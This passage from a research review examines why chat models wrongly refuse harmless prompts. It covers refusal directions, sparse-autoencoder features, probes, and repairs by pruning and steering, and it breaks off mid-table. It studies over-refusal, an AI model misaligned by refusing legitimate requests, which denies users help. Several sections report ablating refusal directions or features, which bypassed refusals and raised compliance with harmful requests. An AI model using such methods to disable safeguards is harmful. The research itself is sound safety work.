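The shared core may mostly represent the decision to refuse. Joad and colleagues measure the features just before the model answers, and they acknowledge that measuring earlier might separate features driven by the request from those driven by the coming response. The XSTest results are also limited as evidence about over-refusal, because the features were selected by comparing requests the model rightly refused with ones it rightly answered. This comparison leaves out false refusals, so the selected features may not be the ones that cause them.

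Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that training directions can give a better trade-off than computing them by subtracting averages. They trained each direction to cause refusal when added and stop it when ablated, while changing the model's answers to harmless prompts as little as possible. On XSTest, steering with these directions produced more correct refusals than steering with the usual direction at any given level of false refusals. The nearly uniform trade-off that Joad and colleagues found may therefore result partly from computing directions from averages.

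Wollschläger and colleagues also found whole sets of refusal directions in chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Each set forms a cone, which contains every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero,

where the b vectors are perpendicular to each other. The cones had up to five dimensions. Perpendicular directions were not necessarily independent, since ablating one could weaken the model's representation of another in later layers. When the researchers trained directions that did not affect each other in this way, removing four or more together from Gemma 2 2B stopped more refusals than removing the usual direction.

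This suggests that refusal has several partly separate mechanisms, which fits Lindsey and colleagues' finding that refusal features in Claude form loose groups. But a direction trained to control refusal may be one that the model rarely uses. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by finding text that weakened one of the independent directions when added to a harmful prompt. However, they trained all the directions towards the same example answers and didn't examine base models, so the cones don't show what refusal training created.

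### New or reused features in chat models

A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once. Each feature has a single activation but two vectors, one for each model. If the base model's vector has almost no length, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, measure this with

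Δ = ½ [1 + (‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / max(‖d(chat)‖, ‖d(base)‖)].

A feature with Δ near 1 appears only in the chat model, and one with Δ near 0.5 is about equally important in both. If the chat vector has length 2 and the base vector has length 0.1, Δ is 0.975.

Minder and colleagues applied this to the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and found that the standard crosscoder wrongly marked many shared features as specific to the chat model. Its training penalises long vectors, which can shrink a feature's base vector to zero even when the base model contains that feature. A different training method largely removed the problem.

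The features that still appeared only in the chat model included several for refusal, with different triggers. One fired on requests for harmful instructions. Another fired strongly on a hostile remark about French people but not at all on "How to build a bomb?" About 40% of the features specific to the chat model fired mainly on template tokens, where other studies have also found signs of refusal. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which extends the method to unrelated models, reports a mechanism for refusing copyright requests in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B.

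These results don't establish that chat training creates refusal features. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires in different situations.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning mostly reuses features the base model already had. They trained SAEs only on base models and applied them to the chat versions, where the fraction of unexplained variance rose by only about 7 to 9 percentage points. They also made separate lists, for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, of the 64 features that fired most strongly on harmful prompts relative to harmless ones. Only five features appeared on both lists.

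They then used each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction. The next table gives the results on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

| Features used | Cosine with refusal direction | Safe answers to harmful prompts after ablation | Harmless prompts refused after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 most harm-related in the chat model | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| 64 most harm-related in the base model | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

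The features from the chat model clearly affect refusal, and all of them come from a dictionary learned on the base model. Galichin and colleagues therefore conclude that fine-tuning made existing features respond to harmful requests. However, their method can't detect a new feature, because a base model's SAE can only represent activations using the features it already has. A cosine of 0.51 also leaves 74% of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained, and that part could contain something new.

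Training does not fully explain the small overlap between the lists, because the researchers read the chat model at the end of its template and the base model at a line break after the instruction. Some features may also respond to sentence form rather than harmfulness, since the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, including AdvBench and Alpaca.

Reconstruction error is also a problem for crosscoders. Minder and colleagues gave the upper layers of Gemma's chat model partly altered activations and measured how closely its output matched the original. Over full answers, supplying the chat model's error term helped slightly more than supplying its reconstructed features. In the first few words, where most refusals begin, the features helped much more. The features therefore probably capture the start of a refusal better than the rest of the answer.

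On balance, the evidence suggests that refusal training reuses existing features for particular harms, and changes when some features fire and how they affect refusal. Nous Research's *Model Neuroscience* reaches a similar conclusion about individual neurons. In its experiments, steering changed the behaviour of base models very little, although the relevant structure was already present. It is still unclear whether training creates the general harmful-request features.

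Reusing existing features could plausibly explain some false refusals. If training connects an existing violence feature to refusal, that feature will probably still activate on harmless text about video games or history. None of these studies of base and chat features tests this on wrongly refused prompts.

### Adjusting one feature without disturbing others

Suppose a harmful-request feature sums three earlier features (violent wording, intent to hurt someone and invasion of privacy), and the model refuses when the total exceeds 0.5. The table shows the totals for three requests before and after two possible repairs.

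| Request | Earlier features | Original total | Harmful-request feature halved | Violent-wording feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill a Python process | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Kill a person | 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Find someone's private address | 0, 0, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Both repairs stop the false refusal, but halving the general feature also makes the model answer the privacy request, while removing the violent-wording feature leaves the other two refusals in place. Developers would therefore do better to adjust features specific to one subject than those that many kinds of refusal share. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, for instance, reports that ablating the vector of a single refusal feature in Qwen 1.5 0.5B bypassed refusals slightly better than ablating the usual refusal direction.

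Real features are less neatly separated than those in the example. Yeo and colleagues found that suppressing features specific to one kind of harm did little to stop refusals in Llama, possibly because other features do the same job. A similarly narrow change might therefore leave false refusals in place too. It may also affect answers on unrelated subjects. Prakash and colleagues found that removing their features worsened the model's text prediction slightly more than removing the refusal direction did.

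Researchers also can't easily tell whether a feature is a stable part of the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting weights. Each had about 131,000 features, and only 30% were shared. A feature that seems specific to violent wording in one SAE might be split into several in another.

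Developers who want to adjust a feature could start with harmless prompts that the model refuses and look for features that are more active on them than on similar prompts that it answers. After weakening one, they should check that the model still refuses matched harmful prompts and that its refusals on other subjects haven't changed. Repeating the search with a second SAE would help show whether the feature is an artifact of the first.

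## Direct studies of wrongly refused prompts

Most of the experiments so far compare clearly harmful requests with clearly harmless ones. Several groups have instead examined a model's internal states on harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. Some find that these states resemble those for clearly harmless requests, others that they resemble those for harmful ones. The groups measured the states at different places in the models and used different kinds of prompts, which may explain much of the disagreement.

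### Harmless tasks applied to harmful text

Maskey and colleagues studied a different kind of over-refusal from the Python question. They gave Llama 3.1 8B harmless tasks on sensitive texts, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas at home. They counted a refusal as wrong whenever the task was harmless, however harmful the text was.

The main experiment placed varying texts inside five task frames, which are fixed instructions, for translation, sentiment analysis, decryption, answering questions from supplied documents, and rephrasing. The researchers treated rephrasing as potentially harmful because a request to make a call for violence more persuasive is harmful in itself. The model wrongly refused 28 translation prompts and 20 sentiment analysis prompts, but no decryption or document question prompts. These results on how over-refusal varies between tasks therefore come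 from only two tasks.

To see how the model's states grouped the prompts, the researchers used the silhouette score. For each prompt it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to the other members of its group and b is the average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 2 and b is 4, s is 0.5. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap.

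The score peaked at 0.45 in layer 12 when the researchers grouped prompts by task, but at only 0.17, in a later layer, when they grouped the prompts within each task by whether the model refused. A wrongly refused translation request therefore lay among the translation requests the model answered, not among the harmful requests it refused.

This doesn't necessarily mean the model read the request as harmless. All translation requests open with the same instruction, so the task may account for most of the distance between prompts. If two tasks are 10 units apart and harmful and harmless texts are only 2 apart, a harmful request will still be closest to other requests for the same task.

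The researchers also computed an over-refusal direction by subtracting the average state for answered harmless requests from the average for wrongly refused ones. In layer 17, this direction had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction for correct refusals, so the two overlapped only partly. In a larger test with twelve tasks, the cosine similarity was 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma 3 4B, so the two kinds of refusal may be fairly distinct in Llama and nearly the same in Gemma.

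Maskey and colleagues used probes to tell wrong refusals from correct ones, but they acknowledge that the probes may have relied on wording, so the results add little here. Another of their probes identified the task with 80% accuracy at the first layer because each task had its own standard instruction.

### Removing refusals of harmless tasks

Interventions provide better evidence that the two kinds of refusal differ. Maskey and colleagues compared ablating the usual refusal direction with SafeConstellations, a steering method they developed for particular tasks.

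| Refusal rate (%) | Before | Refusal direction ablated | Task-specific steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks | 55 | 25 | 0 |
| Harmful requests | 65 | 20 | 30 |

Both methods made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. Ablation reduced these correct refusals more than it reduced false ones, and afterwards the model refused harmless tasks slightly more often than harmful requests. Task-specific steering eliminated the false refusals but also removed more than half of the correct ones.

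The task-specific method has an advantage because developers choose in advance which tasks are harmless. This advantage may have little to do with how the model interprets the text. If the method detects a translation request and pushes the model to comply, it can prevent a false refusal even if the model still misinterprets the text.

The researchers also looked for individual attention heads that caused the false refusals. They replaced one head's output at the final token with its output from a prompt that the model had answered. Even for the most influential heads, this turned only 3 of 49 false refusals into answers. Refusal apparently depends on many parts of the model, so repairing one head would probably achieve little.

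### Harmless prompts encoded as harmful

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *ProSafePrune*, that a chat model internally misreads harmless prompts with alarming wording because some of its parameters encode too much harmfulness.

They measured this at seven weight matrices in each layer, four in attention and three in the MLP. For each matrix, they averaged the output over all tokens in the prompt and trained a probe on that average to distinguish safe from harmful instructions. They then recorded the probability of harm the probe assigned to harmless prompts with alarming wording.

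In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, this probability was high in the early layers and lower in the middle ones. It rose again in the deeper layers of Llama 2 but stayed much lower in Llama 3. Llama 2 also refused 38.5% of the harmless prompts in PHTest, another over-refusal test, while Llama 3 refused 10.5%. The pattern fits the claim that models refuse harmless prompts because they encode them as too harmful, but the two models differ in many other ways.

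Averaging over tokens can also overstate how harmful a prompt is in the model's final interpretation. Suppose the eight tokens of "How do I kill a Python process?" have harm scores of 0, 0, 0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 0.3, but the score at the last token is only 0.1. The later words "Python process" can't change the model's state at "kill". This effect could explain a high average, but it doesn't readily explain why the average rises again in Llama 2's deeper layers.

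The probes may also respond to wording more than harm, as Wang and colleagues found with similar probes.

### Pruning the excess

Chen, Hu and colleagues' repair changes the weights directly. They passed 200 safe prompts, 200 harmful prompts and 200 harmless prompts with alarming wording through the model. For each group and weight matrix, they used singular value decomposition to find the 16 directions that best captured the matrix's outputs. A projection Π keeps the part of an output that lies along a group's directions and discards the rest. They combined the three projections into

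Ω = (I − Π(safe)) Π(harmful) Π(alarming),

where I leaves a vector unchanged. Reading from right to left, Ω keeps what an output shares with the alarming prompts, then what that part shares with the harmful prompts, and finally removes anything shared with the safe ones. The new weights are

W′ = (I − λΩ) W,

where λ sets the strength of the change.

For example, suppose an output consists of three numbers, one each for ordinary content, alarming wording and harmful intent. Safe prompts use only the first number, alarming but harmless prompts use the first two, and harmful prompts use the last two. With λ at 0.9, pruning changes an output of (2, 3, 1) to (2, 0.3, 1). This removes most of the signal from alarming wording and leaves the signal for harmful intent intact, although real directions won't separate this neatly.

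The next table converts the paper's compliance rates on harmless prompts into refusal rates. The first four test sets contain harmless prompts and the last two contain harmful ones.

| Refusal rate (%) | OR-Bench-Hard | PHTest | XSTest, safe | OKTest | AdvBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, before | 89.0 | 38.5 | 34.0 | 41.7 | 100.0 | 96.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, pruned | 27.0 | 5.5 | 11.2 | 18.3 | 98.5 | 94.0 |
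| Llama 3 8B, before | 67.0 | 10.5 | 5.2 | 24.0 | 99.0 | 95.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, pruned | 29.0 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 18.7 | 96.5 | 93.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 16.5 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 16.7 | 99.5 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, pruned | 9.0 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 15.0 | 98.5 | 88.0 |

Pruning made Llama 2 better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, as well as more willing to answer. On PHTest and JailbreakBench, its sensitivity (d′) rose from about 2.0 to 3.2, and its criterion (c) rose from −0.7 to about zero, which means it was less biased toward refusing. But most requests in AdvBench and JailbreakBench are openly harmful, so the results don't show whether the pruned model still refuses harmful requests that look nearly harmless.

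Pruning four middle layers of Llama 2 lowered refusals on OR-Bench-Hard from 89% to 27%, whereas pruning the last four lowered them only to 87%. This is evidence that the fault behind these refusals isn't confined to the final step of choosing words. However, the residual stream may already carry the refusal signal by the late layers, and pruning those layers' outputs would not remove it.

Removing all the harmful directions not shared with safe prompts, whether or not alarming prompts shared them, cut refusals on OR-Bench-Hard to 9.5%, but also cut refusals on JailbreakBench to 71%. The model evidently uses some of the same information for correct and false refusals. That information could represent harm, alarming wording or an early tendency to refuse, and pruning doesn't show which.

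### Prompts near the safety boundary

Other researchers describe over-refusal as a problem at the boundary between requests a model treats as safe and those it treats as unsafe. Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, plotted the last layer's state at the final token in two dimensions. Prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset often lay near the boundary between harmless and harmful prompts. But the model computes its first word directly from this state, so prompts that it could easily either answer or refuse should lie near the boundary, whatever the reason.

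Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, report a stronger resemblance between OR-Bench prompts and harmful ones. They trained probes on the last input token of 100 Alpaca instructions and 100 malicious prompts in three chat models. The probes classified the OR-Bench prompts much as they classified the malicious ones. In Llama 3 8B, the logit lens showed both "sure" and "unfortunately" for the OR-Bench prompts, which suggests that the model tended toward both complying and refusing.

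The probe result doesn't show that models refuse prompts because they interpret them as malicious. One of the three models, Qwen2.5 7B, answered 83.5% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts in Chen, Hu and colleagues' tests. If a probe labels these prompts malicious in a model that usually answers them, the label doesn't reliably predict refusal. The probes' only harmless training examples were also ordinary Alpaca instructions, so the probes may have classified the OR-Bench prompts as malicious because of their alarming wording alone.

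In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that harmful and over-refused prompts formed visibly different groups at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B, but the groups increasingly overlapped in deeper layers. They suggest that the model initially retains information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompts and then becomes more conservative.

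A probe might still separate groups that overlap on such a map. In a similar case, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, used k-means clustering, which groups similar states without using labels, on XSTest prompts in models they had trained to refuse. It separated safe from unsafe prompts with less than 76% accuracy at every layer. Tsatsos's probes did much better on XSTest, so the relevant information can be present without determining the main clusters.

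### Disagreement over harmless prompts

A model that reads the quoted text in a translation request as harmful may be right about the text, but it would be wrong to refuse the harmless task of translating it. With the Python question, the mistake is to read the question as harmful at all. A single harmfulness score can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't show whether it applies to the text or to the whole request.

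In Maskey and colleagues' larger experiment, Llama wrongly refused 36.7% of translation requests and 24.0% of requests for keywords, but only 1.6% of requests to label parts of speech. The model could refuse or accept the same text depending on the task, the researchers report, so alarming words alone can't explain these refusals.

The labels also depend on the task. The researchers count some refusals to draft a message or continue a passage as correct because the output could repeat or extend harmful content. Someone who considered those requests harmless would calculate a higher over-refusal rate from the same answers.

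OR-Bench prompts vary widely in how suspicious they look. Pan and colleagues found that many prompts in the full set lay close to plainly harmless ones and that models rarely refused them. Chen, Hu and colleagues defined their pruning directions using OR-Bench prompts that GPT-4o had rated as moderately harmful. If some of those prompts are borderline, a moderately high harm score may not be a misreading.

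*Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that name the same event or institution. The harmless prompt asks for a factual explanation, while the harmful one asks the model to advocate or persuade. Comparing a model's internal states on these pairs would show whether it distinguishes the requested action from the subject.

### Reconciling the readings

According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, at the last token of the request, models represent wrongly refused prompts as more like harmless ones. The next table compares this result with the other interpretations.

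| Source | Where researchers read the state | Harmless prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* | Request's last token | Direct requests that the model refused | Closer to answered harmless requests |
| Maskey and colleagues | Final token | Tasks on sensitive text that the model refused | Close to answered requests for the same task |
| Chen, Hu and colleagues | Average over tokens | Alarming wording | Harmful in early layers, and again in Llama 2's deeper layers |
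| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Last input token | OR-Bench | Similar to malicious prompts |
| Pan and colleagues | Final token, last layer | OR-Bench-Hard | Often near the boundary |
| Chen, Hao and colleagues | Last token | Prompts from over-refusal tests | Distinct at layer 13, then increasingly overlapping |

Token position probably explains part of the disagreement. If the input includes a chat template, its last token is the position where Zhao and colleagues also found that wrongly refused prompts looked harmful. But position can't explain all of the disagreement. Cao and colleagues' probes flagged far fewer OR-Bench-Hard prompts at the last token of the request than at the last token of the template, but mainly because the probes' cutoffs differed.

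Layer depth may explain another part. Chen, Hao and colleagues and Chen, Hu and colleagues found clearer separation in Llama 2's middle layers than in its deeper ones. This pattern would appear if the model interpreted a prompt reasonably well in the middle layers and then prepared to refuse it in the deeper ones. But Chen, Hu and colleagues averaged over tokens, and in a long prompt the final position should contribute little to the average. Their deeper-layer result is therefore harder to explain by a refusal decision that appears only just before the answer.

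Maskey and colleagues' results differ between Llama and Gemma, which suggests that the choice of model matters too. But model choice can't explain the whole conflict, because studies on both sides used Llama 2. Researchers could take the prompts that Llama 2 actually refuses and compare probe readings at the request's last token, at the template's last token and averaged over all tokens. If the probes were all trained on the same data, this comparison would show how much of the conflict comes from the method.

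On current evidence, over-refusal probably has more than one cause. A model can refuse to translate a harmful sentence even when it correctly recognises what the sentence means, and it can also give too much weight to an alarming word. It is less certain whether a model comes to represent an ordinary prompt, like the Python question, as harmful.

### How refusal spreads during training

Training on harmful requests can produce false refusals without changing how a model represents harmless ones. In the rule w·h(x) > t, suppose that h stays fixed. A training step that makes the model readier to refuse a harmful request x adds a small multiple of h(x) to w. The score of another prompt x′ then changes by

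Δ score(x′) = η h(x′)·h(x),

where η is the size of the step.

In the earlier two-number example, where the first number represents harm and the second violent wording, the Python question had the state (0.2, 0.7) and the question about killing a person had (0.9, 0.9). Training the model to refuse the question about killing a person raises that question's score by 1.62η. It also raises the Python question's score by 0.81η, of which 0.63η comes from violent wording. The Python question could eventually cross the threshold even though its state had not changed.

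Lu and colleagues measured a similar effect in whole networks. They trained three base models on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. Refusals of harmful prompts and of alarming but harmless prompts rose together. The researchers measured similarity between prompts using the neural tangent kernel, which estimates how strongly training on one prompt affects the model's first output token on another. The similarity between XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts was already high at the start of training and stayed fairly stable, so they traced over-refusal to pretraining.

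This evidence supports the idea that refusal spreads between prompts that were already similar, but it doesn't show that base models misread the harmless ones as harmful. XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts deliberately share words. The safe prompts were also more similar to ordinary Alpaca prompts than the Alpaca prompts were to each other, so two prompts can score as highly similar by this measure when neither is harmful.

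A further experiment somewhat strengthens the case that similarity causes false refusals. Before refusal training, Lu and colleagues trained the base models to separate their internal states for harmful prompts from those for alarming but harmless ones. In Llama 3 8B, this reduced false refusals on OR-Bench from 41% to 15%, while the share of safe answers to harmful requests fell only from 93% to 91%. Adding the same harmless prompts to ordinary refusal training left false refusals at 41%, so the improvement depended on how the model was trained on them.

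Chen, Hao and colleagues report that refusal can spread to harmless prompts even when the training data include correct answers to them. The weight changes that taught Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests were more similar to those that would make it reject wrongly refused prompts than to those that would make it answer them. Training on harmful requests can therefore partly counteract training on helpful answers. The test started with a chat model, so it doesn't show how refusal first developed.

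### Refusal triggers in the training data

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* looks for the harmless parts of harmful training requests that a model learns to associate with refusal. GPT-4o removed the harmful intent from each request while keeping as much else as possible. For example, it changed a request about breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents into one about retrieving them legally. The researchers also produced three increasingly loose rewordings of each cleaned request.

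These prompts were tested on a version of Llama 3 8B that had already been modified to stop refusing. Before refusal training, the model refused 3.6% of the cleaned requests. After training on a mixture of harmful requests and ordinary Alpaca instructions, it refused 71.4% of the cleaned requests and 45.4% of the loosest rewordings. Most of these refusals did not occur before training.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* also reports that harmless prompts the model refused had internal states closer to those of the cleaned requests than prompts it answered did. The researchers measured this only after training and at the final token, so the similarity may partly reflect that the model was about to refuse both. The result doesn't show that training changed how the model interpreted the prompts.

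The training had also made the model much more likely to refuse in general. In one comparison, a model trained with Alpaca as its harmless data refused 95.8% of school mathematics problems and 99.9% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts. Replacing the roughly 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 cleaned requests matched to the harmful ones reduced these rates to 1.0% and 59.2%. However, the success rate of attacks on SorryBench, a set of harmful requests that the model should refuse, rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

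### Evidence about what training changed

Chen, Hu and colleagues provide one of the few direct signs that training can raise the harmfulness score a probe reads from a model's internal state. Pruning Llama 2 lowered its average score on alarming but harmless prompts from 68.1 to 49.3 out of 100. When they then trained the pruned model to refuse such prompts, the score rose to 70.9. Because this training deliberately taught false refusals, the result is weaker evidence about ordinary refusal training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

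Of these direct studies, only Lu et al. start with base models. Maskey et al.; Chen, Hu et al.; Zhang, Chen et al.; Pan et al.; and Chen, Hao et al. analyse chat models. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* compares models before and after refusal training, but it starts from modified chat models, which may retain effects of earlier safety training.

Lu and colleagues' results and Tsatsos's probes on base models suggest that some of the overlap between harmful prompts and alarming but harmless ones comes from pretraining. Refusal training then teaches the model to refuse harmful prompts, and because of the overlap it may also refuse harmless ones. Neither study follows the same harmless prompts from a base model's interpretation to a chat model's refusal, so it is unclear how often refusal training also changes the interpretation.

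## Repairs for over-refusal and what their results show

Each repair for over-refusal changes a particular part of the model, so its results are evidence about which part causes the problem. If developers change only the decision to refuse, and the model then answers harmless prompts but still refuses similar harmful ones, the model could probably tell them apart before the repair. Most studies of repairs use openly harmful requests instead, which makes this hard to judge. Chen, Hao and colleagues divide existing repairs into those that reshape the refusal boundary during training and those that make targeted interventions. They note that neither kind explains much about why models trained on correct labels still refuse harmless prompts.

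### Moving the threshold or separating the groups

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 harmless but ambiguous prompts and 100 harmful prompts that resemble them. Each group's refusal scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The harmless prompts average 0, the harmful ones average 2, and the model refuses any prompt that scores above 0.5.

One possible repair raises the threshold to 1.5. Another keeps the threshold at 0.5 and lowers every harmless score by 1. The last column of the table adds 100 openly harmful prompts, whose scores average 4.

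| Prompts refused | Benign ambiguous (of 1,000) | Similar but harmful (of 100) | Openly harmful (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 309 | 93 | 100 |
| Threshold raised | 67 | 69 | 99 |
| Harmless scores lowered | 67 | 93 | 100 |

Each repair prevents 242 false refusals. Raising the threshold also makes the model answer 24 more of the similar harmful prompts, so it is worthwhile only if answering one of them does less damage than about ten false refusals. Lowering the harmless scores doesn't make the model answer more of these harmful prompts. A developer who tested only openly harmful prompts would barely notice this difference between the repairs.

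Some studies report a trade-off score that averages performance on harmless and harmful prompts. In this example, when the harmful prompts resemble the harmless ones, raising the threshold leaves the average error rate at 18.8% because it exchanges one kind of error for the other. When the harmful prompts are openly harmful, the same repair appears to cut the average from 15.4% to 3.7%.

### Removing a false-refusal vector

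Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, looked for a direction that causes false refusals but not correct ones. They averaged a model's activations on 128 OR-Bench-Hard prompts that it was likely to refuse, then subtracted the average for 128 Alpaca instructions. Ablating the resulting vector in Llama 2 7B raised compliance with OR-Bench-Hard prompts from 14.8% to 100%. It also raised compliance with harmful requests from 2.3% to 46.1%, so false and correct refusals evidently share much of their signal.

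The researchers therefore removed the overlap between the two. If w is the false-refusal vector and v is the correct-refusal vector, scaled to length one, the adjusted vector is

w′ = w − λ (v·w) v.

For example, if w is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), setting λ to 1 gives (0, 4), which is perpendicular to v. Setting λ to 0.5 gives (1.5, 4), which keeps half of the overlap with v. Ablating the fully adjusted vector (λ = 1) gave the results below, with compliance rates converted to refusal rates. MMLU tests general knowledge.

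| Before → after (%) | OR-Bench-Hard refused | JailbreakBench refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 39.1 → 25.8 | 95 → 95 | 52.9 → 52.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.7 → 52.4 | 96 → 94 | 66.9 → 66.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 85.2 → 34.4 | 97 → 95 | 47.6 → 47.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.5 → 73.3 | 98 → 96 | 53.6 → 53.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 95.3 → 69.5 | 95 → 95 | 63.8 → 63.4 |

In Llama 2 7B, sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.8 to 2.0, so the model became better at distinguishing harmful from harmless prompts, not just more willing to answer. The improvement did not fully carry over to the harmless prompts in OKTest, where compliance rose by at most six points and fell by one point in two of the models. The vector may therefore partly capture features specific to OR-Bench, the source of its prompts.

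Wang, Hu and colleagues also tested Llama 2 7B on XSTest's unsafe prompts, which resemble the safe ones. According to human raters, the repaired model complied with 85.2% of the safe prompts and none of the unsafe ones. This is some of the best evidence that a repair can remove false refusals while keeping correct refusals of similar requests, though it covers only one model. SCANS, a steering method that first classifies each request, complied with more of the safe prompts (91.8%) but also with 6.5% of the unsafe ones, and its MMLU accuracy was 40.5%.

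The result suggests that some false refusals depend on a signal that correct refusals hardly depend on. This signal could reflect too much weight on alarming wording. It could also reflect the start of a refusal, since the vectors come from the template's tokens, where a refusal may already be forming. Llama 2 13B still refuses nearly three quarters of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, and these and the other remaining false refusals may depend on the signal shared with correct refusals.

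Lowering λ removes some of that shared signal too. When a user asked how to cut the heads off fish for cooking, Llama 2 7B refused with λ at 1. At 0.8 it agreed to help but warned that cutting off the heads could harm the fish's health, and at 0.6 it gave instructions. Lower values also increased compliance with harmful requests, though it rose more slowly in Llama 2 13B than in the smaller models.

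*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* describes a similar separation in steering more generally. Steering vectors can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests, but the component that causes this contributes little to the intended effect. The paper's method removes that component while limiting any increase in false refusals.

### Steering by task and switching refusal on

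SafeConstellations, a task-specific steering method from Maskey and colleagues, stopped false refusals on harmless tasks but also removed more than half of the correct refusals. Developers could check whether the remaining refusals are correct by asking the model to do two tasks with the same text, such as translating a threat and making it more persuasive, and seeing whether it refuses only the second.

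SafeSwitch adds refusals only when an internal monitor predicts a harmful answer. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, trained one probe to detect harmful requests and another to predict whether the model would comply. The monitor multiplies their outputs:

p(unsafe answer) = p(harmful request) × p(compliance).

SafeSwitch multiplies the probability that a request is harmful by the probability that the model will comply. If the product is above 0.5, SafeSwitch adds weights to the model's output layer that make the model refuse and explain why. For example, if a request has a 0.9 probability of being harmful and the model has a 0.7 probability of complying, the product is 0.63 and SafeSwitch adds the weights. If the model already seems likely to refuse the same request, with a compliance probability of 0.1, the product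 is 0.09 and SafeSwitch does nothing.

This design cannot correct the original model's false refusals, because a low score leaves its answer unchanged. In Llama 3.1 8B, SafeSwitch reduced compliance with harmful requests from SORRY-Bench from 58.1% to 6.6%. But the model's score on an over-refusal test, where higher is better, fell from 73.5 to 62.5. The three other models' scores fell by 9 to 23.5 points. SafeSwitch still caused far fewer false refusals than keeping the extra weights on all the time, which lowered Llama's score to 36.5. SafeSwitch had little effect on general ability. Factual question answering was almost unchanged, and scores for following instructions fell by 1.6 to 5.5 points.

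The fall in harmful compliance comes partly from training on SORRY-Bench requests. When Han and colleagues trained the extra weights only on another benchmark, the model complied with 29.6% of SORRY-Bench requests. They report no results on matched pairs of harmless and harmful prompts.

The monitor misjudged some harmless questions about historical events, violent games and films, and ordinary situations described in alarming words. XSTest contains similar prompts. To cancel false refusals, a detector such as Latent Guard would have to handle these cases well.

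### Retraining the representation

*Just Enough Shifts* (Dabas, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents ACTOR, a method that fine-tunes a single layer to change where prompts lie along the refusal direction. It uses the layer where harmful and harmless prompts form the most distinct groups, which is layer 13 in Llama 2 7B.

Their reasoning starts from a threshold rule, R·a > d, where a is the prompt's activation, R is the refusal direction and d is the threshold. The smallest change that brings a refused prompt to the threshold is

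Δa = [(d − R·a) / ‖R‖²] R.

If R is (2, 0), d is 5 and a is (3, 4), then R·a is 6 and the smallest change is (−0.5, 0). A prompt further above the threshold needs a larger change. Searching for the right change for every prompt would be slow, so ACTOR bases the change on the size of the prompt's component along R. This component correlated at 0.63 with the smallest change that made the model comply, so it accounts for only about 40% of the variation in that change.

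During training, ACTOR slightly reduces this component for harmless prompts and increases it for harmful ones. It trains on harmful requests, 210 ordinary requests and 100 harmless prompts with alarming wording, and needs no example answers. When Dabas and colleagues shifted every prompt by the same amount instead, the model produced nonsense.

MOSR takes a different approach. Zhang, Chen and colleagues designed it to strengthen a chat model against jailbreaks while limiting the false refusals that such training usually causes. They train the model to change its internal states for harmful requests paired with harmful answers, but give less weight to examples that resemble OR-Bench prompts. The weight of example i is proportional to

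exp(−cos(h(i), m) / T),

where h(i) is the example's internal state, m is the average state for 1,000 OR-Bench prompts, and T controls how uneven the weights are. With T at 1, an example with a cosine of 0.9 gets about 45% as much weight as one with a cosine of 0.1. The training data also include the start of a harmful answer before some refusals, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse solely on the basis of the prompt.

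The next table averages false refusals over five test sets for ACTOR and three for MOSR. For harmful prompts, ACTOR's results cover AdvBench requests, while MOSR's show the share of harmful requests and jailbreak attacks that failed to produce a harmful answer.

| Before → after (%) | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful requests refused or attacks resisted | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
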